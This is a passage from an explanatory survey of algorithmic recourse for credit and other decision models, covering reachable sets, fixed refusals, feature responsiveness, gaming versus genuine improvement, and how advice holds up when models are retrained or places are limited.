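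The researchers tested how such limits affect the advice, using a semi-synthetic loan dataset with seven features. People could in principle change four of them: income, savings, and the length and amount of the loan. The researchers had no representative data on real preferences, so they simulated preferences by randomly choosing which features each person could change. They compared an exact search with a neural network. The search used the true causal equations and could recommend only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely in the data as the person's original one. The network gave advice much faster, but plausibility was only one of its training objectives.

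| Features each person could change | Exact search: advice works | Neural network: advice works | Neural network: plausible profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features instead of four, the exact search could help only about half the people. The network seemed to do much better, but more than half of its recommendations led to unlikely profiles. A lender's claim that 96 percent of refused applicants have recourse would therefore be true only if all of them could change all four features. The simulation can't show how many features real applicants can change. People for whom no action works raise separate problems.

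Soft constraints were less of an obstacle to finding advice. When simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty without ruling any out, the exact search still found working advice for 95.9 percent. Giving each feature a penalty that rose evenly with its rank reduced the share of people whose advice included their hardest feature from 61 percent to 44 percent. That share is still large, and the advice is useless to anyone in it who cannot change that feature at all. A form that asks only for a ranking would not identify those people.

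Budde and colleagues cite psychological and qualitative studies suggesting that letting people rank their preferences takes little effort and improves satisfaction and trust in decision-support systems. But people can be satisfied with advice and never carry it out. In the internship experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, most participants preferred the counterfactual even though it did not lead to more successful reapplications than a list of skills. To test tailored recourse convincingly, researchers would need to follow refused applicants for months and count how many acted on the advice and got approved.

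### Who carries the burden

Recourse requires work from the person who was refused and leaves the model unchanged. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who defend recourse, worry that disadvantaged people may need it most often but have the least time, energy, money and social connections to use it. Budde and colleagues add that it can present structural limits as personal failings. If a bank tells someone how to qualify and they don't manage it, they may get the blame, even if nobody in their position could have followed the advice.

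To see whether an audit could miss this, the researchers assigned a race at random to the people in their loan data, so that race had no connection with income or any other feature. Each person could change two features. Ninety percent of white applicants but only 5 percent of non-white applicants received a "privileged" profile, in which those features were more likely to be income and savings. In the other profile, they were more likely to be the amount and length of the loan. The effort the advice required and its plausibility then differed between racial groups, and non-white women fared especially badly. An audit that assumed everyone could change every feature would have missed the racial gap. Because the researchers built the inequality into the simulation, their results can't show how large such gaps are in real lending.

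The burden can include giving up a better option. Someone who plans around the invented bank's formula might turn down the job at 45,000, losing 7,000 a year, to get the loan six months sooner. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse usually begins after the target, such as credit or a job, has been fixed, so nobody asks how it became worth pursuing. Ji also argues that misdirection does the most harm to disadvantaged people, because they have less room to experiment and suffer more when a plan fails.

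People who build recourse tools can answer part of this objection, because the same tools can show when the model should change. Ustun and colleagues audited credit models trained on data about 30,000 people, varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer features. Changing the setting barely affected accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median shift people needed to change their decision, from 20 percentiles to 39, and left some people with no recourse at all. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one recording whether they had defaulted recently. The invented bank could do something similar by ignoring old missed payments. If one of the applicant's three missed payments were old enough to be ignored, the applicant would qualify without doing anything.

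In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, mimicking the shortage of young adults in credit data. The median young adult who was refused needed to shift some feature by at least 14 percentiles for approval under the first model and at least 66 under the second. The lender's choice of data caused this difference, so the applicants are not at fault for it.

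These results weaken the claim that the burden has to fall on the refused person, but they don't oblige a lender to act. Ustun and colleagues suggest that the law could require recourse audits, or a list of workable actions for everyone a model turns down. An audit would still overstate people's options if it assumed they could all change the same features. Withholding the advice wouldn't help applicants, who would face the same formula with less information. The objection to putting the burden on applicants is strongest when a lender offers advice instead of fixing a model it could easily improve.

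Even a better model can't provide childcare or bring jobs to a town, so Budde and colleagues propose combining recourse with social interventions, in which governments or other third parties take on some of the burden. They acknowledge that this would need public money and political support. Their method relies on applicants to report their limits truthfully, which is reasonable when exaggerating only gets them worse advice. But if reporting more limits also brought more help, some people would have a reason to exaggerate.

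## People for whom no action works

Recourse tools search for the easiest action that leads to approval, but for some people no such action exists. Suppose a retired person with a pension of 30,000 and no missed payments applies to the invented bank. The pension doesn't grow, and the applicant has no job in which to build up years, so the score will stay at 30. The bank could truthfully say that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, but that wouldn't help this applicant get a loan.

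### Reachable sets and fixed predictions

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, developed a way to find such people before a lender starts using a model. They begin with the reachable set, which contains every combination of feature values a person could come to have:

R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}

Here A(x) is the person's action set, which includes doing nothing. A prediction is fixed if the model gives the same answer for every profile in the reachable set. If that answer is a refusal, the person cannot get credit whatever they do. Kothari and colleagues call this preclusion. The retired applicant's reachable set contains the current profile and versions of it with more missed payments, and the bank would refuse them all.

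A model can refuse some people no matter what they do, even if nobody intended that. In a small example from the paper, a lender knows whether each of 150 past borrowers had applied before and whether each was 60 or older.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
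| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The most accurate model follows the majority in each row and makes 48 mistakes. Both features can only change from no to yes. The 42 people in the last row can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so their reachable set contains only the profile they already have. The model refuses all of them permanently, including the 15 who would have repaid. The only way to give them recourse is to approve the whole row, which would raise the number of mistakes to 60.

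### Checking every reachable profile

A lender can show that someone has recourse by finding one action that works, but to show that a prediction is fixed, it has to rule out every action. Kothari and colleagues' procedure does this in three steps.

The lender first writes down which features can change and how. Some constraints apply to a single feature, and others connect several. For example, someone who marries stops being single, and someone whose bank account gets two years older also ages by two years.

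The software then builds the reachable set. Starting from the person's current profile, it uses integer programming to find the smallest change that satisfies every constraint, and adds the resulting profile to the set. It rules out that change and searches again, repeating both steps until no permitted change is left.

Finally, the software runs the model on each profile in the set. If the model approves any of them, the answer is "yes", meaning the person has recourse. If the set is complete and the model refuses every profile, the answer is "no". If the software had to stop before completing the set and has found no approval, it abstains.

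Reachable sets can be huge, since twenty yes-or-no features that can each change freely give more than a million profiles. The software saves work by listing the possible values separately for each group of features that can change independently of the others, and then combining the lists. Because the sets don't depend on the model, a lender can build them once and use them to test many models, including ones whose inner workings it can't see.

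In some cases, simple counting can replace the last step. Kothari and colleagues prove that a model must offer a person recourse if

share of all repayers the model refuses < share of all repayers who are in the person's reachable set

In the small example, 15 of the 90 repayers are in the last row. A model that refused fewer than 15 repayers overall would have to approve at least one person in that row, and therefore everyone in it. The most accurate model refuses exactly 15, one too many for the guarantee to apply.

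### Fixed refusals in credit data

Kothari and colleagues applied the procedure to three public datasets: 5,842 home equity applications released by the American scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit applicants, and 120,268 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as the invented bank's formula does, and random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

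| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No kind of model had the fewest fixed refusals on all three datasets. Random forests had the most on two and almost none on the third.

These percentages depend on what the researchers assumed people could change. They used only constraints they considered indisputable and applied them to everyone, but some are debatable. For the German data, they treated the amount and length of the loan as unchangeable, although an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan. For the FICO data, they also held fixed an external estimate of the applicant's risk, which would presumably improve along with the rest of the record. Both choices could have led them to overestimate the number of people without recourse.

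Constraints that apply to everyone can also make the number of people without recourse look too low. Most people's incomes can rise, so a general audit of the invented bank would probably count the retired applicant as having recourse. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify models as safe. If people disagree about what applicants can change, the researchers suggest running the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts, so that any fixed refusals it finds don't depend on disputed assumptions.

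The results also come from models the researchers trained themselves, not from a lender's system. The procedure can prove that no action works only if each feature has a limited number of values, so the researchers sorted continuous features into bands, such as monthly income above 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000. The study shows that ordinary training can produce many fixed refusals, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real borrowers.

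### Impossible advice

Someone with no recourse may still receive advice. Kothari and colleagues tested the tool by Ustun and colleagues and DiCE, a popular counterfactual generator. Between 2.2 and 57.7 percent of refused people received advice that was impossible to follow, depending on the dataset, model and tool.

Both tools can check constraints on single features, but they miss some constraints that link features. In the FICO data, for example, one feature records whether a person has at least two instalment loans, and another records whether at least two of them have an outstanding balance. A tool that changes each feature separately could recommend having two loans with a balance but fewer than two loans in total. That mistake is easy to see, but others are hard to spot in long lists of changes. For the XGBoost model on the FICO data, DiCE gave impossible advice to 42.1 percent of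 refused people, and about 27 percent received advice that changed five or more features.

DiCE found no action for another 42.7 percent and suggested trying different settings. About half of these people did have recourse and the rest had none, so a lender can't treat a failed search as proof that no action would work.

With weak enough constraints, nearly everyone seems to have recourse. On the FICO data with logistic regression, the tool by Ustun and colleagues found an action for 99.9 percent of refused people when it checked only which features were fixed and which values were valid, but for 95.5 percent of refused people the action was impossible. When the tool also checked which features could only rise or only fall, it found actions for 85.9 percent, and 41.1 percent of refused people still got an impossible one. Since 77.8 percent actually had recourse, most of the people who got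 impossible advice under the stricter constraints must have had a real option that the tool missed. (The paper's main text gives the figure of about 99 percent for constraints that include direction, but its detailed results don't support this.)

### Reasons without recourse

The lists of reasons that many American lenders compile with attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP can mislead people in a similar way. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon and colleagues use the name "reasons without recourse" for listed features that a person could change without getting a better decision. They propose choosing features by a responsiveness score instead:

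μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approve | a in Aⱼ(x) )

Here Aⱼ(x) contains the ways a person could change feature j, together with any side effects on other features. The score is the share of these changes that lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Every possible change that adds a guarantor leads to approval, so the guarantor feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

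A high score doesn't mean a change is easy. Suppose the invented bank's original applicant earns 38,000 and needs 41,000, and that income can only rise in steps of 1,000. If the bank counts incomes up to 42,000 as reachable, two of the four possible values work and income scores 0.5. If it counts incomes up to 58,000, eighteen of the twenty values work and the score is 0.9, although getting a raise of 3,000 is just as hard as before. Cheon and colleagues describe a version of the score that accounts for how hard each change is, but a lender would still need to know how hard it is for each person.

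They tested the scores on the same three datasets. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0 percent of refused people could get approved by changing one feature, 36.8 percent had to change two or more together, and 22.2 percent had no recourse. The researchers then used LIME and SHAP to list up to four reasons for each refusal. For 92.7 percent of refused people, the LIME list contained no feature that they could have changed on its own to get approved. The same was true of 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists.

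Even a perfect method could name a feature that was enough on its own to reverse the decision for only 41.0 percent of refused people. SHAP did so for 22.7 percent, a little over half of those it could have helped, and LIME for 7.3 percent. Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP lists raised SHAP's rate only to 29.7 percent. Some of the lists that named no such feature may have included part of a combination that would work, but the applicant couldn't tell which part.

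Naming the right feature may not be enough either. In another test, Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the Give Me Some Credit data without sorting the features into bands. One applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66 percent or below about 50 percent, but not at 55 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing income alone only if they earned at least 581 less. Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME lists included a feature that reliably led to approval once it changed past some threshold in the direction most people would expect. This is a fault in the model as well as in the lists, and a lender could avoid it by training a model that never penalises a higher income.

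Two papers, one by Cheon and colleagues and one by Kothari and colleagues, give very different figures for XGBoost on the FICO data. In the earlier paper, 22.3 percent of the people the model refused had no recourse, compared with 53.1 percent in the later one, which doesn't explain the difference. The data and constraints are probably the same, because the figures for logistic regression and random forests match exactly, but the XGBoost models appear to differ. On all three datasets, the later paper's accuracy for XGBoost matches the earlier paper's accuracy for random forests to three decimal places. The labels may have been mixed up, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to XGBoost in general.

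### Whole groups without recourse

An audit of past applicants can miss people who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead look for confined regions, which are ranges of feature values where nobody can change their prediction. Their method, ReVer, finds the largest such region defined by an upper and lower limit on each feature, and proves that nobody in it has recourse.

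The proof shows that the limits contradict the condition for approval. For the invented bank's retired applicants with pensions of at most 39,000, income (counted in thousands) can't rise above 39, years in a job remain at zero, and missed payments can only lower the score. Their score is therefore at most 39, while approval requires at least 40. The bank would refuse everyone in this group, and an auditor could prove it without seeing any applications.

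Lawless and colleagues divided the FICO data into 155 groups by features that people can't change. When they checked only the people in the training data, everyone seemed to have recourse in 91.6 percent of the groups. Using ReVer, they proved that every possible person had recourse in only 54.2 percent, so the first check had missed possible people with fixed predictions in 37.4 percent of the groups. Many of these people may be rare or may not exist. The test data included someone the first check had missed in only 1.9 percent of the groups. A lender is more likely to encounter such people as it scores more applicants, or applicants unlike its past ones.

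The same method can audit a published scoring system when the data behind it is private. Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score uses 37 features, including age and sex, and rates an offender as low-risk below 5 points. Lawless and colleagues allowed everything in the criminal record to change but held age and sex fixed. ReVer found two groups that could never get a low-risk rating, one of them men aged 21 to 25. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) points out that men under 21 can't get one either, and that earlier outside audits had missed this. The audit doesn't settle whether age and sex should count for so much in sentencing, which is a moral and legal question.

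ReVer works only with models that use a weighted sum or can be rewritten as one. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues developed a test for any model, including those with continuous features or uncertain side effects. It draws reachable profiles at random and checks how many get the desired prediction. If none of them do, the number of draws needed to call a prediction unresponsive is

n > log α / log(1 − τ)

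Here τ is the share of reachable profiles that could lead to approval and that the auditor is willing to overlook, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With τ at 1 percent and α at 5 percent, the auditor needs 299 draws. If at least 1 in 100 reachable profiles led to approval, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 5 percent. Finding no approvals does not prove that nothing works, because the draws might have missed a rare but realistic option.

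The researchers ran this test on a model they had trained to predict rearrest, using data on 29,400 defendants from New York State. Of the people it predicted would be rearrested, 17.3 percent had fixed predictions, even though the test allowed their earlier arrests to fall to zero. Nobody can undo an arrest, so the test showed more about what the model relied on than about what defendants could do. The researchers then relaxed one constraint at a time and traced most of the problem to age at release and a record of drug abuse.

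### What a lender can do

A lender that finds fixed refusals can often reduce them by choosing a different model. On the FICO data, logistic regression and random forests were almost equally accurate, but 22.2 percent of the people refused by logistic regression had no recourse, compared with 31.3 percent for random forests. On the Give Me Some Credit data, random forests nearly eliminated fixed refusals, but both papers report that they were less accurate than logistic regression.

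Changing the features a model uses can also help, as Ustun and colleagues suggested for records of old defaults. In the example with 150 borrowers, removing age would leave two groups, first-time applicants and people who had applied before. Most people in each group repaid, so the most accurate model would approve everyone. Of the people the lender used to refuse, 15 would repay and 27 would not.

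Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the lender learns from its loans. As Kothari and colleagues point out, a lender sees repayments only from people it approves. People who would be refused whatever they did therefore never get a chance to prove the model wrong, and the lender may keep overestimating how risky they are.

If the lender keeps the model, it can still stop giving misleading advice. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from people with fixed predictions and notifying developers or regulators. They also suggest warning people who need to change several features together that changing one won't be enough. But withholding the explanation leaves refused applicants guessing. It seems better to tell them plainly that the lender has found nothing they could change to get approved by this model. They could then avoid wasted effort, look for a mistake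 in the decision or apply elsewhere. Another lender might well approve them, because Kothari and colleagues found that equally accurate models can leave very different people without recourse.

### Where fixed predictions are useful

Some systems should be hard to influence. A platform that uses a model to detect automated accounts doesn't want their owners to escape detection by posting a little more often. It can use the same tests to find predictions that an account's owner could change too easily.

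Cheon, Stewart and colleagues compared 901 models for detecting bots on Twitter. In the most accurate model, 60.0 percent of predictions were open to manipulation. They tested each model against realistic changes and found one that cut this to 9.9 percent. Its accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a random bot above a random human account, was 0.727, compared with 0.763 for the most accurate model. A model that used only features nobody could change was immune to manipulation, but its accuracy was 0.570, not much better than guessing.

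A model that is hard to manipulate is also hard for honest users to influence when they want to change its decisions. If a platform mistakes someone's real account for a bot, that person can't correct the mistake by behaving differently and has to get the platform to review the decision.

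## Gaming, genuine improvement and advice that expires

The owner of a bot account can vary its posting times to make it look human, and a borrower can pay off a debt to get a loan. Both change a model's inputs, but only the borrower changes the outcome the model is meant to predict. A decision-maker that rewards changes like the bot owner's will make more mistakes until it adjusts its model, and it may then refuse people who followed the earlier advice in good faith.

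### Telling gaming from improvement

Gaming means changing the features a model uses without changing the quality it is meant to predict. Improvement means changing the quality itself, such as the ability to repay a loan. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. Its model favours people who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Studying for the degree teaches people software engineering. GitHub activity usually reflects skill too, but anyone can inflate it by installing a tool that posts trivial changes every day.

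Many actions are harder to classify. Someone who owes 900 on a credit card with a limit of 1,000 is using 90 percent of their available credit. Opening a second card with the same limit cuts that to 45 percent, although they still owe 900. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses dummy credit card accounts as its example of gaming. But a second card might also help someone avoid missing a payment during a month without pay, or tempt them to borrow more than they can repay. Whether opening one counts as gaming depends on how the person uses it.

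Whether buying a certificate is gaming or genuine improvement depends on what the employer wants to predict. An applicant who pays for a certificate without taking the course learns nothing, so it is gaming if the employer cares about skill. If the job legally requires the certificate and the employer wants to know who can start next week, having it may be a genuine improvement.

The definition of gaming is too broad for keywords on a CV. Suppose two applicants add the word "Python", but only one of them can program in it. Neither edit changes anyone's skill, so strictly speaking both are gaming. But an employer should welcome the edit by the applicant who knows Python, because it makes the prediction more accurate by adding a skill the CV had left out.

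Gaming need not be dishonest, because people can follow advice in good faith and still be no more likely to repay a loan. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming" for this reason and calls this the defiant case. In the compliant case, people who reach a new profile become as likely to repay as others who already had it.

### Strategic classification and the case for secrecy

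Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, developed a theory of how people respond to a published rule. They describe a game between a Jury, which publishes the rule, and a Contestant, who knows it and changes features whenever approval is worth more than the effort. The Jury looks for the rule that makes the most correct decisions after everyone has responded:

max over f: Pr( f(x after responding to f) = true label of x )

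The true label is that of the original, unchanged person, so the theory treats every response as gaming.

Suppose anyone can use easy tricks to add up to 3 points to their score at the invented bank. With a threshold of 40, the bank would approve people whose real score is 37. It could raise the threshold to 43 to approve only the people it originally wanted, but applicants with a real score of 40 would then have to use the tricks to qualify. Those who didn't know the tricks, or thought it wrong to use them, would be refused the loan.

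Finding the best rule is usually much harder than adding 3 points. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for costs with a simple structure, called separable costs. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if the Jury knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally best is also hard, assuming the complexity classes P and PLS differ. Both are worst-case results, so they don't show that a bank with a simple scoring formula would have trouble.

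Decision-makers often give gaming as a reason to keep their models secret. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) connects this worry with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's example, a family learns that a model uses the number of books at home to predict students' success, and buys more books.

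This is a good argument for secrecy about features that are easy to fake and hard to check, such as books or keywords. It is much weaker for missed payments, because people avoid new ones by paying on time, which is what the bank wants. SCHUFA can publish its points for settled defaults for much the same reason. Secrecy doesn't eliminate gaming, since people can guess what raises their score, and König and colleagues cite research on strategic behaviour by people who have no direct access to the model. It also prevents honest applicants from finding out what to improve or whether the decision-maker got something wrong.

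A decision-maker that cites gaming should therefore be able to identify which features are at risk of being gamed. It could verify those features or stop using them, though dropping them can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did with the Twitter bot detectors.

### When people follow the advice and the bank retrains

Advice can go wrong even if the bank publishes its rule and everyone acts honestly. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey research on performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. For example, a bank might charge higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Recourse also changes the data, because it deliberately moves refused people to profiles that the model approves.

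At the invented bank, 88 of every 100 people who score 40 repay, which is the lowest rate the bank accepts. Suppose the repayment rate rises by 1 in 100 with each extra point. The bank advises many people who score 37, and they raise their scores to between 40 and just under 42 through changes that don't affect their ability to repay, so they still repay at a rate of 85 in 100. If they make up half the people at each of those scores, the repayment rate is 86.5 in 100 at a score of 40 and 87 at 41. No score below 42 now meets the bank's minimum rate, so the bank raises the threshold to 42. An applicant who got the recommended raise to 41,000 and reached 40 is refused again, even if that raise was a real improvement. If everyone who followed the advice had improved as much as their scores suggested, the bank could have left the threshold at 40.

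König and colleagues define when advice survives this kind of retraining. The new data is a mixture:

new data = α × original applicants + (1 − α) × refused applicants after following the advice

A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if the best model for the new data still approves every profile in that group that the old model approved. This must hold however many people follow the advice. The definition assumes that the chance of success required for approval stays the same and that only the model's estimate of who meets it changes.

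Whether advice survives depends largely on whether it targets causes or effects of the quality the model predicts. A master's degree makes someone a better engineer, whereas GitHub activity is a result of being one. At the bank, income probably helps cause the ability to repay, while missed payments are mostly an effect of lacking it. The researchers compared three methods:

| Method | Finds the easiest change that | After retraining |
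|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | gets the old model's approval | can fail |
| Causal recourse | probably gets the old model's approval, counting side effects | can fail |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | probably makes the person qualified | survives under the conditions below |

They prove that, if no hidden factor influences several variables at once, advice can become invalid in only two ways. One is that it tells people to change an effect of the outcome the model predicts. For example, a model might decide whether patients in a closed psychiatric facility can have a day out, using a general risk score and a short examination of their mood. If refused patients learn to give better answers in the examination, the examination becomes less informative. The retrained model then relies on the general score and again refuses everyone whose general score is unfavourable.

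Advice to change a cause can also fail if an effect influenced the original decision or the choice of advice. In the paper's example, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and all of them are active on GitHub. Among people without a degree, only the qualified are active. The model accepts applicants with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified, so it rejects only those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to be less able to work independently, a trait the company doesn't record. After getting a degree, only about 18 percent of them are qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from other applicants with a degree. If they make up 20 percent of the new data, the retrained model rejects all applicants with a degree, including those who had one from the start. A rule that advice must make each person at least 50 percent likely to be qualified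 would have prevented the company from recommending the degree.

König and colleagues show that advice that leaves effects alone is guaranteed to stay valid under either of two conditions. The unrecorded influences must either change at random before the person reapplies, as a patient's daily mood might, or stay the same and combine with the recorded features in certain regular ways, such as by addition. In tests on five kinds of synthetic data and a model of college grades, improvement-focused advice kept its acceptance rate even where the second condition wasn't met. With the other two methods, acceptance in the grades test fell by nearly 80 percent after retraining on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the test shows how badly advice can fail but doesn't measure how often that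 happens. A decision-maker also needs to know which features are causes, and credit records alone rarely reveal this.

### Can repeated retraining settle down?

If retraining makes its advice invalid, the bank could issue new advice and retrain again. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model at which this cycle stops. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own advice produces gives the same model.

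They assume that the model adds up weighted features, that the decision-maker knows the causal graph, and that the difficulty of a change rises with its square. The best action is then

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

where w contains the model's weights, G describes how changes spread from one feature to others, C measures how hard each feature is to change, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The person's own features don't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. The model also has no approval threshold, because it predicts a score that everyone tries to raise.

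The researchers prove that repeated retraining converges if κ is small enough. They estimated the limit at about 0.00000001 for their two credit datasets, so the proof guarantees stability only when people barely respond. In practice, full retraining also converged at much higher values, depending on the data. It converged within a few rounds at every κ they tested on records from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, but never at values of 5, 10 or 15 on partly synthetic loan data.

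The stable models predicted better than models that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. That helps the lender, but someone who followed an earlier model's advice before the process settled may still be rejected.

### Advice that expires for other reasons

Models also change for reasons unrelated to recourse. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made the first systematic attempt to measure how such changes affect advice. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, and trained a second model in the same way on newer data, data from another place or corrected data. They then counted how often the second model would refuse people who had followed the advice. In data on criminal justice, education and credit, all three kinds of change could invalidate advice, even when it came from causal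 methods.

They also proved that cheaper advice is more likely to expire, assuming that the model shifts randomly with no average direction. Cheap advice takes people only just past the threshold, where even a small shift can leave them on the wrong side. For a model that adds up weighted features and whose boundary shifts by δ against applicants, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average margin by which the advised profiles clear the old threshold. If the invented bank raised its threshold by 2 points, 86 percent of the advice would fail if the average margin were 1 point, and 39 percent if it were 4 points. The formula assumes that the search for advice is equally likely to stop at each step, which is only roughly true of real software.

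Robust recourse deliberately adds a safety margin. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) describes the usual version, which assumes that no weight will change by more than a fixed amount and chooses the best action for the worst model within that limit. Suppose each of the invented bank's three weights could move by 0.05. At an income of 41,000, the applicant's worst possible score would be 37.6. To be sure of approval, the applicant would need an income of about 43,500, a raise of 5,500 instead of 3,000. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) instead limits the combined change in all the weights, which led to advice that changed fewer features. In both versions, the protection ends if the model changes by more than the assumed limit.

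The longer an action takes, the more time there is for the model to change. Beretta argues that causal recourse methods leave out the time actions take to have an effect, and that this can worsen inequalities for disadvantaged groups. An applicant who can move straight into a better-paid job may qualify before the model is next retrained, while one who has to wait eighteen months may not.

### When places are limited

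Even a real improvement may not be enough if the decision-maker can approve only a fixed number of people. A university with 100 places admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores, so the score needed for admission depends on who else applies. If everyone it refused improves by the same amount, many of them will be refused again.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of competition in *Setting the Right Expectations*. In each round, refused people received advice and could act on it before reapplying, while newcomers joined the pool. The researchers measured recourse reliability, the chance that someone who did what the advice required would succeed. Advice was rarely reliable across nine versions of the simulation, each lasting 50 rounds.

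Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, tried to make advice stay valid for a set number of rounds. In their simulations, people who reached the most recent threshold succeeded only about 40 percent of the time. The researchers trained a system to predict how applicants would respond and to set a higher target, which could raise the success rate above 80 percent. But fewer people reached the higher targets, and fewer still when the advice had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one. The results also depend on the researchers' assumptions about how likely the simulated applicants were to give up or succeed.

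*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies a decision-maker that always accepts the same share of people, so no method can create more places. If it accepts 40 percent, at most two thirds of the people it first refused can get in, and only by displacing everyone it first accepted. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, people advised to reach the original threshold put in effort without significantly improving their overall chances.

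Jabbari's alternative also decides who should receive advice. On one synthetic dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target raised average effort by about half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the share accepted only from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. Withholding advice can save people from wasted work, but it also gives the decision-maker power over who gets to try. The method was not designed for fairness, and on census data it advised 83.9 percent of eligible men and 66.7 percent of eligible women. Acceptance rose by 23.1 percentage points for men and 11.4 for women.

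Sometimes a person can apply to several decision-makers. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, matched 200 refused people with 15 providers that had 200 places between them. Everyone could get a place, but not always with the provider whose requirements were easiest for them to meet. They scored each match lower the more effort it required. The best matching reached 84.1 percent of the ideal total score on credit data and 83.2 percent on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Moving places between providers raised both figures to 100 percent, or to 94.8 and 93.1 percent when large moves were penalised.

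These results require a central planner who can assign applicants and reallocate places. Competing banks have no such planner, and defendants can't choose their court. The figures also depend on how steeply a match loses value as effort rises. They are more useful as a measure of what uncoordinated advice might waste than as a plan for lenders.

### Can recourse increase mistakes?

Fokkema and colleagues asked whether recourse makes decisions more or less accurate overall. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10 percent chance. It is wrong about 10 of them. If it advises them all to move just far enough to be approved, the result depends on whether they really improve:

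| | Would repay | Bank's decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10 | Refuse all | 10 |
| Compliant: real improvement | 50 | Approve all | 50 |
| Defiant: no improvement | 10 | Approve all | 90 |

Mistakes rise even in the compliant case, because the advice moves people from a region where the model is usually right to one where it is right only half the time. The researchers prove that this happens whenever some refused people act on the advice. The proof assumes that the model is the most accurate possible, that people at its boundary have exactly a 50 percent chance of either outcome, that both kinds of mistake count equally, and that the advice takes people only as far as the boundary. In an example with two bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from about 10 percent to 31 percent with real improvement and to 50 percent without it.

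More mistakes don't necessarily make anyone worse off. If the bank earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, the 50 repaid loans in the compliant case cancel out the 50 defaults, and the bank does no worse than if it had refused everyone. Forty more people are able to repay a loan, but defaulting can badly hurt the 50 borrowers who do. In the defiant case, the bank loses money.

A further theorem, for models that are only nearly optimal, predicts more mistakes in the compliant case if the refused people who take the advice are clearly more likely to default than to repay. The invented bank doesn't meet this condition, because 85 of every 100 people it refuses at a score of 37 would repay. If they all truly improved to match others who score 40, the bank's mistakes about them would fall from 85 to 12 in 100. The theorem also doesn't apply if the advice takes people well past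 the boundary, where the model's confidence is high again, though getting there takes more effort.

In experiments, offering recourse usually increased errors. With Wachter and colleagues' method on census data, the error rate rose from 21 to 30 percent for logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 percent for boosted decision trees. Nobody had followed the advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate what would have happened.

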